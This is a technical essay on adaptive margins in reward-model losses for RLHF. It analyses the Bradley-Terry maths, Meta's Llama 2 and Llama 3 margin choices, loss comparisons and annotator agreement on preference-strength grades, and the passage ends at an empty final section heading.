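# Adaptive margins in reward model training and the cost of labelling a margin for every preference pair

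## How a reward model learns from pairs, and what a margin changes

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score for how good the answer is. Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text much as it would continue on the internet, so developers train it further to give good answers. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer that a training program could maximise, but people can pick the better of two answers. Developers therefore gather many such judgements and fit a reward model to them. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

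*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, since both supply the rewards, but developers have to learn the reward model from data. Most reward models are language models with a small added linear layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a score.

The training data are preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Annotators can often also say how strong the preference is, for instance that the chosen answer is much better or only slightly better. According to Lambert, the usual practice is to discard this information and keep only which answer won. One way to keep it is to add a margin to the training loss, a number that sets how far apart the two answers' scores ought to be. The drawback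 is that somebody has to rate the strength of every preference, or a program has to find a substitute for the rating.

### From pairs to a loss

The standard loss goes back to a model of contests that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each contestant has a hidden strength s above zero, and contestant i beats contestant j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). Neural networks produce scores that can be negative, so write each strength as e^r, where r is the score. For a chosen answer with score r_c and a rejected one with score r_r, the probability that the chosen answer wins is

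P = e^(r_c) / (e^(r_c) + e^(r_r))

Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_c) gives

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_c − r_r))) = σ(Δ)

Here Δ = r_c − r_r is the score gap, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which converts the gap to a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that the chosen response is preferred, a gap of 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap. The scores can't be rescaled as freely, because a gap of 1 always means 73%. A margin of 3 is therefore a large requirement, and a margin of 0.1 is a very small one.

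Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(Δ), which is the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded choice.

Gradient descent adjusts the network using the slope of this loss. The slope with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)), which equals −σ(−Δ). So in each training step, a pair pushes its own score gap up in proportion to σ(−Δ), its gradient weight. This is also the probability that the model currently gives to the rejected answer winning. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) describes the same factor as a weight that emphasises undertrained cases, which is a fair description when the labels are right.

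If four pairs, A to D, have score gaps of 2.0, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.0 at some point in training, their gradient weights are 0.12, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.27. The model already separates A well, so A has little further effect on it. C has about five times A's weight because the model scores its rejected answer higher than its chosen one. C may be a hard pair, where the chosen answer is better for a reason the model has not learned yet. Or the annotator may have clicked the wrong answer, in which case the pair with the largest weight pushes the model in the wrong direction. A single binary label contains nothing that distinguishes these two cases, so the loss treats them the same.

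Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same loss to train the language model without a separate reward model. It scores an answer as β·log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the model being trained gives the answer, π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it, and β is a constant. Because the loss is the same, a change to the Bradley-Terry loss usually carries over to DPO.

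### What a margin adds

Suppose one prompt asks for a drug dose, and the chosen answer is right while the rejected one would poison somebody. Another prompt asks for a birthday message, and the chosen message has a slightly nicer second line. Both pairs carry the same label and enter the loss in the same way. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) criticizes DPO for this, because the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that one answer beats another but not how much better it is.

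Each preference label records only which response was preferred, not how strongly. If a hundred people judged the same pair, the share of votes would determine the gap between the two scores. But training sets of this kind seldom have that many votes on a pair, and vote share is not quite the same as strength of preference. Ten readers can all prefer the message with the nicer second line, but only slightly. A reward model does learn something about degree by generalising across pairs, because whatever decides most comparisons in the data ends up changing the scores a lot.

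The idea of requiring a gap of a certain size is older than language models. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the support vector machine of 1995, a classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. In 1999 Herbrich and Weston let that distance differ from example to example, which made the classifier less sensitive to outliers. Later work did something similar with triplet losses, which face recognition systems use. The network takes two photos of one person and one of somebody else, and must place the stranger's photo further from the first photo than the second is, by at least a margin. The closest precedent for the formula itself is probably the softmax margin of Gimpel and Smith (2010), which penalises more serious mistakes more heavily. Amini and colleagues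 show that with two answers per prompt, it has the same form as their own loss, as long as the margin is never negative. Meta made the first large use of a margin in a reward model in 2023, for its Llama 2 language models.

The margin loss subtracts a number m from the score gap before the logistic function sees it:

−log σ(Δ − m)

The derivative has the same form as before, with Δ − m in place of Δ, so the gradient weight becomes σ(m − Δ). This is the weight the pair would get without a margin if the chosen answer had scored m points lower. Pair D, with a gap of 1.0 and a margin of 1, gets a weight of 0.50, the same as a pair with no margin whose two answers score equally. A margin that varies from pair to pair is called an adaptive margin.

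With the logistic loss, a pair still affects training after its gap Δ exceeds m, so it is a bit too strong to describe m as a minimum gap that the model must reach, as people often do. The hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), which support vector machines typically use, does switch off once the gap reaches m. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *APLOT* that the logistic weight is at least 0.5 whenever the gap is at or below the margin (the formula in their main text omits the σ, but the inequality is correct with it restored). The weight passes smoothly through 0.5 at Δ = m and keeps falling above it, but never reaches zero.

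A margin that is the same for every pair makes the model concentrate less on hard pairs, although Li and colleagues also argue that a margin makes it concentrate on them more. With a margin of 1 on all four example pairs, the weights become 0.27, 0.62, 0.82 and 0.50. Every weight rises, but A's more than doubles while C's grows by less than a third, because no weight can exceed 1 and C's was already 0.62. C's share of the total push drops from 45% to 37%. With a margin of 3, it drops to 28%, and A's share climbs from 9% to 21%. Shares matter more than totals because Adam, the optimiser used in most training runs of this kind, largely cancels out the overall size of the gradients.

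So a uniform margin shifts weight towards the pairs that the model already gets right. A margin can favour hard pairs only if the rule that sets it gives them larger values, as Li and colleagues propose. A rule that follows strength of preference will tend to favour easy pairs instead, because the pairs that people call "much better" are mostly easy. If A gets a margin of 3 for being a clear case and the other three get none, A's weight is 0.73, the largest in the batch, ahead of C. That may be sensible, since strong preferences are less likely to be labelling mistakes, and perhaps the reward model should score the two responses in such pairs far apart. But this is a different aim from learning the hard cases, even though both methods are called adaptive margins.

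### Three uses of strength, one name

Subtracting a number inside the logistic function is only one thing to do with a rating of strength. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the number outside. Their scaled loss is

−m·log σ(Δ)

with m = 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. The gradient weight is then m·σ(−Δ), the ordinary weight times m. Wang and colleagues suggest thinking of it as putting the pair into the dataset m times over. Unlike the margin loss, it makes no assumption about how far apart the two scores should end up. Zero also means something different in the two losses. A margin of 0 gives back the plain Bradley-Terry loss, while a multiplier of 0 deletes the pair.

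The other route is to soften the target. The Bradley-Terry loss implicitly says that the chosen answer should win with probability 1. A softened loss replaces this 1 with a lower number q:

−q·log σ(Δ) − (1 − q)·log σ(−Δ)

Its push on the gap is q − σ(Δ), which is positive when σ(Δ) is below q and negative when it is above, so the gap settles where σ(Δ) = q. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) takes q as an estimate of the true preference probability, for example the share of raters who voted for the answer. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) instead derives q from the strength of the preference. It sets q = σ(γm), where m is the difference in quality between the two answers and γ is a constant tuned on validation data. In the paper's illustration, two poems rated 10 and 1 would get a target near 0.95, and two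 rated 10 and 7 would get about 0.7. This assumes that opinions are divided when the difference in quality is small, but the birthday message shows that this isn't always true.

The three losses behave differently on the four pairs. Each entry below is the push on the score gap in one training step, and a negative entry means the step shrinks the gap.

| Pair | Score gap | No margin | Margin 3 | Scaled by 3 | Soft target 0.75 |
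|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1.87 | 0.37 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

Scaling keeps the proportions between pairs with the same rating and can push C very hard, which is harmful if C's label is wrong. The margin moves all four values closer to 1. Only the soft target can make the model less confident. With q at 0.75, pair A's score gap is too large, and training reduces it. In this respect a margin and a soft target are nearly opposites, since the margin pushes for more separation than the label implies and the soft target for less. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) still lists them as separate tools that can be combined, and reports that the combination works particularly well for pairs with strong preferences.

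Papers use "margin" for all of these, so readers have to check the formula every time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives the heading "Bradley-Terry Loss with Margin" to a loss that multiplies by m, with values of 1, 3 and 10. Somebody who followed the heading and put the 10 inside the logistic function would train a very different model. Pair A would get a weight of 0.9997 instead of 1.19, and nearly every other pair with that rating would also have a weight close to 1 until its gap had grown to about 7, so the loss would hardly distinguish a pair that the model gets right from one it gets wrong. Kim and colleagues use "margin" in the title of a soft-target method. Lambert uses "reward margin" for the score gap itself, and Chittepu and colleagues likewise call a pair's gap under DPO its "implicit margin". Amini and colleagues, who do subtract a number inside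 the logistic function, call it an offset.

### What happens to the scores

Under the plain Bradley-Terry loss the score gap has a definite meaning, and a margin changes it. The cleanest way to see this is to imagine a pair that many people judge, where one answer wins with probability p, and where the margin m is the same whichever answer wins. The average loss is

−p·log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p)·log σ(−Δ − m)

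with Δ measured in favour of the first answer. At the minimum the two pushes balance, so p·σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p)·σ(m + Δ). Writing u for e^Δ and clearing the fractions gives a quadratic:

(1 − p)u² + e^m(1 − 2p)u − p = 0

With m = 0 the solution is u = p/(1 − p), and σ(Δ) correctly equals p. For p = 0.75, the best gap is 1.10 with no margin and 1.78 with m = 1. Since σ(1.78) is 0.86, anyone who reads the second model's scores in the usual way will conclude that 86% of people prefer the first answer, when the true figure is 75%. A margin of 3 raises the gap to about 3.7 and the apparent share to 98%. For p = 0.5 the best gap is zero whatever the margin, because the margin's effects in the two directions cancel. The margin therefore preserves the order of the answers but exaggerates every preference that is not an even split.

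With the scaled loss, the gap stays at 1.10 if the multiplier is the same whichever answer wins, because a constant multiplier doesn't change where the loss is smallest. The gap does change if the multiplier depends on the winner. Suppose the people who favour the first answer call it much better (3) and those who favour the second call it slightly better (1). The fitted odds are then 3p to (1 − p), so a 75% preference for the first answer is fitted as 90%. One might defend that number as a mixture of how many people prefer the answer and how much they care, but it is no longer the probability that the answer wins.

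Amini and colleagues offer another interpretation of the scores that a margin inflates. Suppose each reading of an answer gives its score plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, so that the gap between two answers varies from reading to reading. Then σ(Δ) is the probability that the noisy gap is above zero, and σ(Δ − m) is the probability that it is above m. Under this interpretation, minimising the margin loss means maximising the probability that the chosen answer wins by more than m points. The probabilities of the two outcomes no longer add up to 1 because sometimes neither answer wins by that much. With Δ = 1 and m = 1, the first answer wins by more than a point 50% of the time, the second does so 12% of the time, and neither does in the remaining 38%.

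In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the margin, scaled and soft-label losses all ad hoc, because none comes with a model of how people assign ratings and all need hand-picked numbers, such as 3 rather than 2 or 5 for "much better". They propose ordinal regression instead, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It learns thresholds for the score gap between two responses. For a pair rated "better", the score gap plus noise should fall between the lower and upper thresholds for that rating.

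The complaint about hand-picked numbers seems right, but the complaint about the missing model is only half right, given what Amini and colleagues had already shown. The highest rating has no upper threshold, so its ordinal loss reduces to the margin loss, −log σ(Δ − m), with m equal to the last threshold. The two losses differ on the lower ratings. For a pair rated "slightly better", the ordinal loss favours a small gap, while the margin loss with a small m sets only a soft minimum for the gap and no upper limit.

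Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether the score gaps of a margin-trained model reveal how strong a preference is. They trained reward models with each of the three losses on HelpSteer2, a set of pairs that people had rated on a seven-step scale. They then froze the models, fitted thresholds to the score gaps and used them to predict the ratings of 448 unseen pairs. The margin model predicted the exact rating 16% of the time and came within one step 49% of the time, against 30% and 73% for a model that had learned its thresholds during training. Wang and colleagues, who released the ratings, report that about 22% of the pairs averaged out to no preference and another 33% to a slight one. If the test pairs have a similar mix, always predicting "about equal" would score roughly 22% and 55%, better than all three frozen models. Something probably went wrong in fitting the thresholds, so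 the comparison is weak evidence that margins destroy information about preference strength.

The lost probabilities may matter very little. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, because any monotonic transformation of the true reward serves the later optimisation equally well. This is clearly true if developers use the model to pick the best of several answers. It is less clear for reinforcement learning, where the language model maximises its average score minus a penalty for drift, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. A developer who adds a margin without adjusting the penalty may therefore also change the penalty's effective strength.

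This calculation assumes that a pair has many judgements, but nearly all real pairs have one label. With a single label, −log σ(Δ − m) keeps falling as Δ grows, for every value of m, so no finite gap is optimal. Kim and colleagues make the same point about the plain loss, where a target probability of 1 needs an infinite gap. In practice the scores stay finite because training stops, most often after a single pass through the data according to Lambert, and because all pairs share one network, so similar pairs with opposite labels limit each other's gaps. For a pair with one label, the margin therefore only affects how much of a limited amount of training the pair gets relative to its neighbours, and doesn't set a final gap.

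Much of the evidence on margins comes from one public test, RewardBench. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, in four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). A reward model gets a point whenever it scores the better answer higher, by however little, and the overall result is the average over the four categories. Widening the gap between two answers that are already in the right order therefore doesn't raise the result. If a margin raises it, the margin must have changed the order of some answers the model had never seen, which it can do only by changing how much each training pair influences the model relative to the others.

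## Llama 2's margins from a four-point human rating, and their removal in Llama 3

Meta collected ratings of preference strength together with its ordinary preference labels. Touvron and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, and had to choose one, with no option to declare a tie. The annotator then graded the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The grade probably took little extra time, since the annotator had already read both answers, but that doesn't show how far annotators agree on such grades.

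Annotators judged helpfulness and safety under separate guidelines, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each. The annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons over 14 weekly batches, with 5,561 in the first and 249,356 in the last. Meta added about 1.5 million pairs from public datasets.

Meta converted each grade into a margin m in the loss −log σ(Δ − m), where Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. It tried a small set of margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and a large set (3, 2, 1 and 0), both listed from the top grade to the bottom. The top-grade margins differ considerably, since a score gap of 1 ordinarily means a 73% chance that the chosen answer wins and a gap of 3 means 95%.

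### How much accuracy the margins added

Meta tested the margin only on the helpfulness reward model. It compared versions with no margin, the small schedule and the large schedule, measuring how often each scored the chosen answer above the rejected one on held-out pairs from Meta's own annotators.

| Accuracy (%) | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | All pairs |
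|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The overall gain is about half a point. The gain is largest in the top grade, at 1.6 points, where the large schedule removes about one error in thirteen. In the two middle grades it removes fewer than one in fifty. The top-grade gain raises the average only a little because close pairs make up most of the test set. If the overall figure weights every pair equally, at most about a third of the test pairs can have the top grade, so the gain there adds at most about half a point overall.

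Compared with no margin, the small schedule gained half a point of accuracy on near-ties and the large one lost 0.2 points. That loss is too small to support Touvron and colleagues' conclusion that a larger margin hurts performance on similar answers, and they give no error bars. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons per batch, so the helpfulness test set has at most 14,000 pairs. The standard error of a single overall accuracy is then about 0.4 points, and it is larger for any one grade. Testing the models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but retraining with a different random seed would also change the results. The gain in the top grade looks more reliable, partly because both schedules produced it.

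Touvron and colleagues argue that the reward model's accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chat model. This seems reasonable, since rewarding a much worse answer does more damage than confusing two similar ones. However, they tested the margin's effect only on the reward model's accuracy, not on the resulting chat model.

The experiment also lacks a version with the same margin on every pair, or with the grades shuffled between pairs, so it is unclear whether the grades helped or whether any margin would have had the same effect. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) includes such a control for a different method, which trains on pairs ranked from the strongest preference to the weakest. Even with random rankings, the method beat the plain loss on held-out pairs from the same dataset when both trained for three epochs (passes through the data).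 The advantage disappeared on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. A new loss can therefore raise accuracy on a developer's own test pairs even if its strength information is random, and Meta used its own test pairs.

The margins also pushed the reward model's scores towards the extremes. Touvron and colleagues plotted the test-set scores and found that they split into two clusters, more so with the larger margins. They warn that reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) can be sensitive to such a shift. This didn't affect Meta's training before the fourth version of the chat model, because until then Meta used only rejection sampling, where the model writes several answers and is trained on the one the reward model scores highest, so only the order of the scores mattered.

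### The large schedule on four pairs

Suppose the annotators graded the previous section's example pairs as shown in the table below, with A the clearest case and C the closest. The large schedule then gives A, B, C and D margins of 3, 1, 0 and 2. Each entry is the pair's gradient weight, with its share of the total in brackets.

| Pair | Score gap | Grade | No margin | Small schedule | Large schedule |
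|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | Significantly better | 0.12 (9%) | 0.27 (15%) | 0.73 (27%) |
| B | 0.5 | Slightly better | 0.38 (27%) | 0.46 (26%) | 0.62 (23%) |
| C | −0.5 | Negligibly better/unsure | 0.62 (45%) | 0.62 (35%) | 0.62 (23%) |
| D | 1.0 | Better | 0.27 (19%) | 0.42 (24%) | 0.73 (27%) |

Under the large schedule, the easiest pair gets as much weight as any other. C has a margin of 0, so its weight doesn't change, but its share of the total falls by half because the other pairs' weights increase.

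This may well be a good tradeoff. Annotators agree less often on close pairs like C, and even with no margin, Meta's reward model got only 54.5% of them right, when guessing would get 50%. But an annotator may also choose the lowest grade because both answers are good and the difference is subtle, and a reward model needs to learn these differences once the chat model no longer makes crude mistakes.

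In later batches of Meta's project, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell, because the improved chat models often gave annotators two equally good answers. The later batches were also the largest. Near-ties get a margin of 0, so the plain loss applied to a growing part of the data.

### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

For Llama 3, Meta kept the Llama 2 loss but removed the margin term. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives only one reason, "diminishing improvements after data scaling", and reports no figures for it, so readers can't tell how small the improvement had become or how much data it took.

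For Llama 3, annotators still rated each preference on four levels, the lowest now called "marginally better". Meta trained on the pairs in the top two levels and discarded the rest. Dropping the margin therefore didn't save Meta the cost of labelling preference strength, because it now used those labels to filter the data.

A filter is a blunter way of weighting pairs. Of the four examples, it keeps A and D and gives B and C no weight. With the plain loss, D gets about 70% of the remaining push and A gets 30%. Adding the large margins back would make their shares equal, but across the whole filtered dataset the schedule would have only two values, 3 and 2, which is close to a constant margin. If Meta tested the margin on filtered data, the filter may explain the small improvement just as well as the amount of data does, because it had already removed most of the variation between the margins.

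A margin is also harder to apply to Llama 3's annotations. For some prompts, annotators edited the chosen answer to improve it, which gave three answers in a known order. The four-level grade compares the chosen answer with the rejected one, so Meta would have had to make up a margin for the edited one. The shift in the score distribution probably didn't motivate Meta to remove the margin, because Meta used the Llama 3 reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers, where only the order counts, and trained further with DPO instead of PPO.

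### The Skywork comparison of losses

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) later compared eight losses on about 80,000 preference pairs. They trained Gemma-2-27B, an open language model from Google, with each loss and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
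| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin mean squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

Of these losses, only the hinge loss and the margin mean squared error, (Δ − m)², contain a margin, and both use the same m for every pair, so none has an adaptive margin. The squared error also penalises gaps larger than m, so it pulls every pair towards the same gap, however different the answers are. The focal losses multiply the loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the chosen answer. This shifts training towards hard pairs, whereas Meta's schedules tend to do the opposite.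 The temperature version divides the gap by a constant, and the tempered log changes the curve of the logarithm. Cross-entropy, by far the worst, labels every chosen answer as good and every rejected one as bad instead of comparing the two.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the Bradley-Terry loss is the best overall, but it beats the hinge loss by only 0.5 points. Its lead comes from the two chat categories, and it scores slightly lower than the hinge loss on safety and reasoning. When they removed training pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench and retrained the Bradley-Terry model, its score rose from 93.8 to 94.3, a change as large as its lead over the hinge loss. The comparison is decent evidence that a fixed margin doesn't help much, but we can infer very little from it about Meta's method.

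The choice of data affected the score more than most of the losses did. With the plain loss, the same Gemma model scored 88.1 when trained on a public mixture of 700,000 pairs, 92.6 when trained on the 378,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues started from, and 93.8 when trained on the 80,000 they selected.

### Later reward models

The same group kept the plain loss for its next models and focused on the data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight reward models on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. Their main 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, including RewardBench. The best earlier open reward model in their comparison, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averaged 73.8 with almost nine times as many parameters.

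INF-ORM's developers used strength labels. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, they had GPT-4o grade how much better each chosen answer was. INF-ORM led the open reward models until a much smaller one trained without strength labels overtook it. The two models differ in their data and in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels.

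Liu and colleagues also looked at reward models that others had built from Gemma-2-27B with modified losses or architectures. None beat the group's own 2024 Gemma model on average, but the closest one in their main table scored 71.0 against 71.2, and they limit the claim to this model family. They also warn that results on other benchmarks don't consistently improve as RewardBench scores rise from about 80 to above 90, which applies to the 2024 comparison too.

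NVIDIA also used the plain Bradley-Terry loss, without a margin, in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), even though it had published the HelpSteer2 strength ratings and the scaled loss a year earlier. It trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on human preference pairs for one epoch.

In 2026 Afsharrad and colleagues used Meta's margin loss as a baseline for their new ordinal loss. They trained three language models on each of two graded datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. On RewardBench, the symmetric version of the ordinal loss beat the margin loss in five of the six combinations and tied in the sixth, with an average lead of about 3 points. On RM-Bench, which tests whether writing style misleads a reward model, the average lead was only 1 point, and the margin loss scored higher in two combinations.

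The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of six combinations on RewardBench but lost to it in four of six on RM-Bench, so neither use of the grades is clearly better. The main results leave out the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so they don't show whether a margin from grades is better than ignoring the grades.

### More data or better grades

There is a good argument that strength labels should matter less as data grows. Suppose someone strongly prefers answer A to answer B, but only slightly prefers A to answer C. Then C is probably better than B, even though nobody compared them. Kaufmann and colleagues use this kind of inference to explain why strength helps a reward model generalise. In a large enough dataset, people will have compared many pairs like B and C directly, so the inference adds less, which fits Meta's remark about scaling.

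But adding pairs does not help by itself. Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the model they started with. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open model.

Their curation can also catch wrong labels, whereas a margin only changes how strongly a pair pushes the reward model towards its label, right or wrong. In the large automatic stage, one filter keeps a pair if the current best reward model gives its chosen answer a winning probability above 50%. Pairs A, B and D would pass. C's probability is only 38%, so it would go to language-model judges, which see similar pairs with human-verified labels as examples. They can keep C if it is merely hard, or reject its label if it looks wrong. Liu and colleagues also improved their results by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in discarded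 pairs and training on these too.

The four fixed numbers may also have been too coarse. Meta's schedules give the same margin to every "significantly better" pair, whether it compares a correct drug dose with a dangerous one or a good poem with a dull one. Still, Meta's results don't suggest that the exact numbers matter much, since tripling every margin changed overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. Afsharrad and colleagues tested the grades themselves by moving labels up or down one level. When they moved every label, the RewardBench average stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. They call this essentially unchanged, which is generous for the lowest score, a drop of 3.5 points. The better runs do suggest that a reward model can tolerate quite inaccurate grades, although their method learns its thresholds and can adjust to a shift in the labels. With fixed margins,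 the same shift would directly change the loss.

To separate the two explanations, Meta would have to train reward models on the same unfiltered pairs at several dataset sizes, with and without the margin, and with shuffled grades as a control. Neither Llama paper reports this experiment.

The closest substitute is a small-scale comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues using MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair and marked their preference as slight or clear. Ranking pairs by these stated strengths raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points over the plain loss, which was not statistically significant over 30 runs (p = 0.41). Ranking them by how many of the four annotators agreed raised the score by 3.0 points and matched the plain loss with about 30% fewer pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the weak result for stated strength to noisy self-reports and to their method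 only being able to rank pairs with different labels.

This supports the view that the grades were the weak point, at least on a small dataset. But strength information is still expensive to collect this way, because measuring agreement requires several people to judge every pair. Needing 30% fewer pairs would not offset the cost of using four annotators per pair instead of one.

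## HelpSteer2-Preference and what human strength labels cost

Kaufmann and colleagues found that stated preference strengths barely improved their reward models, and they blamed noisy self-reports. NVIDIA tried to reduce this noise in its 2024 dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, by having several people grade every pair. The dataset shows how well annotators agree on strength and how many of their judgements a developer discards. NVIDIA also trained reward models on the pairs with the plain, margin and scaled losses, which tests whether a margin makes good use of carefully collected grades.

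### How NVIDIA collected the grades

NVIDIA started with about 10,000 prompts, each with two answers, and hired the data-labelling company Scale AI to have three to five people judge each pair independently. Annotators first rated each answer separately on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, then compared the two answers on a six-step scale. Grades of −3, −2 and −1 meant that the first answer was much better, better or slightly better, and 1, 2 and 3 meant that the second was slightly better, better or much better. NVIDIA offered no option for a tie because it wanted annotators to look for small differences. Annotators could choose "neither response is valid" if both answers were too bad to compare meaningfully.

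The guidelines reserve "slightly better" for minor differences in clarity, formatting or taste between answers that are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. "Much better" applies when only one answer is correct or only one follows the instructions, and "better" covers the cases in between. By these rules, the pair with the poisonous drug dose would get a 3 and the pair of birthday messages a 1. Annotators still need a lot of judgement, because a difference in clarity can justify any of the three grades, depending on whether they find it minor, clear or major.

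Each annotator also wrote a justification, about four sentences long on average. Writing it must have added to the time per pair, but a margin doesn't require a justification. Wang and colleagues trained some models to write a justification when choosing between two answers, and the best full version scored 88.1 on RewardBench. The same kind of model scored 90.0 when trained only to name the winner.

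To turn the votes into one label, NVIDIA kept the three closest votes on each pair, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. If those three votes spanned more than two steps, it discarded the pair. For example, if four people vote −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four steps, so the pair is discarded. This rule removed 10% of the pairs. NVIDIA then discarded the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

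These two rules keep a pair with exactly three votes if and only if all three people prefer the same answer, so three binary votes would have selected the same pairs. If all three agree, their grades can't be more than two steps apart and can't average to zero, so the pair stays. If they disagree about the winner, the grades are either more than two steps apart or a mixture of −1 and 1, which averages to a third of a step and rounds to zero, so the rules remove the pair. The grades affect the selection only when a pair has four or five votes, because they then determine which votes NVIDIA ignores as outliers.

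### How far annotators agree on strength

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a quadratic-weighted version of Cohen's kappa. It compares how far apart two annotators' grades are with how far apart they would be by chance:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference on the same pair) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, a disagreement of four steps counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one.

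The raw votes had a kappa of 0.489, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. Keeping the three closest votes and discarding pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and discarding the zeros raised it to 0.878. Most of this increase is automatic, because removing the votes that disagree raises agreement among the rest. The relevant figure for a developer who plans to buy one grade per pair is 0.489.

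Even a kappa of 0.878 is weak evidence that annotators agree on strength. Suppose they always agree on the winner but choose at random between slightly better, better and much better. Two grades for the same pair then have an average squared difference of 4/3, compared with 28/3 expected by chance if each answer wins half the time. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, which is not far below NVIDIA's figure even though the grades carry no information about strength. Some software treats −1 and 1 as neighbouring categories because no grade lies between them, and kappa is then 0.77.

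The strength grades probably contain some information about how much better one answer is than the other. When annotators called an answer much better, their separate helpfulness ratings for the two answers differed by three or four points on a five-point scale in 93% of cases. When they called it slightly better, the most common difference was one point. But the same people gave both sets of ratings in one sitting, so this mostly shows that each annotator was consistent.

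Averaging several votes also makes grades more reliable, even without filtering. If a single vote has a reliability r of about 0.489, the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of an average of k votes, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), gives about 0.74 for three votes and 0.83 for five. This calculation treats kappa as a correlation between annotators, which is only roughly right, but it suggests that a developer who wants dependable grades has to pay for several per pair.

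Different groups of annotators may also use the same scale differently, and averaging within a group can't fix that. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger successor with 40,476 pairs, the same six grades and the same three to five annotators per pair. Scale AI's annotators graded the pairs for general, science and programming prompts, and their averaged grades cluster around −2 and 2. Annotators from another company, Translated, graded the pairs for prompts in languages other than English, and their averaged grades cluster around zero.

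Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to make stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations. Neither explanation is enough on its own, because Scale AI also graded the 2024 dataset, whose grades cluster around zero, and the programming prompts came from the same old collection as the multilingual ones. Whatever the cause, "better" from one group may mean the same as "slightly better" from another, and a margin loss would then train the reward model to produce different score gaps for equally strong preferences. Binary labels avoid this problem because annotators only have to agree on which answer is better.

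### The price of a usable pair

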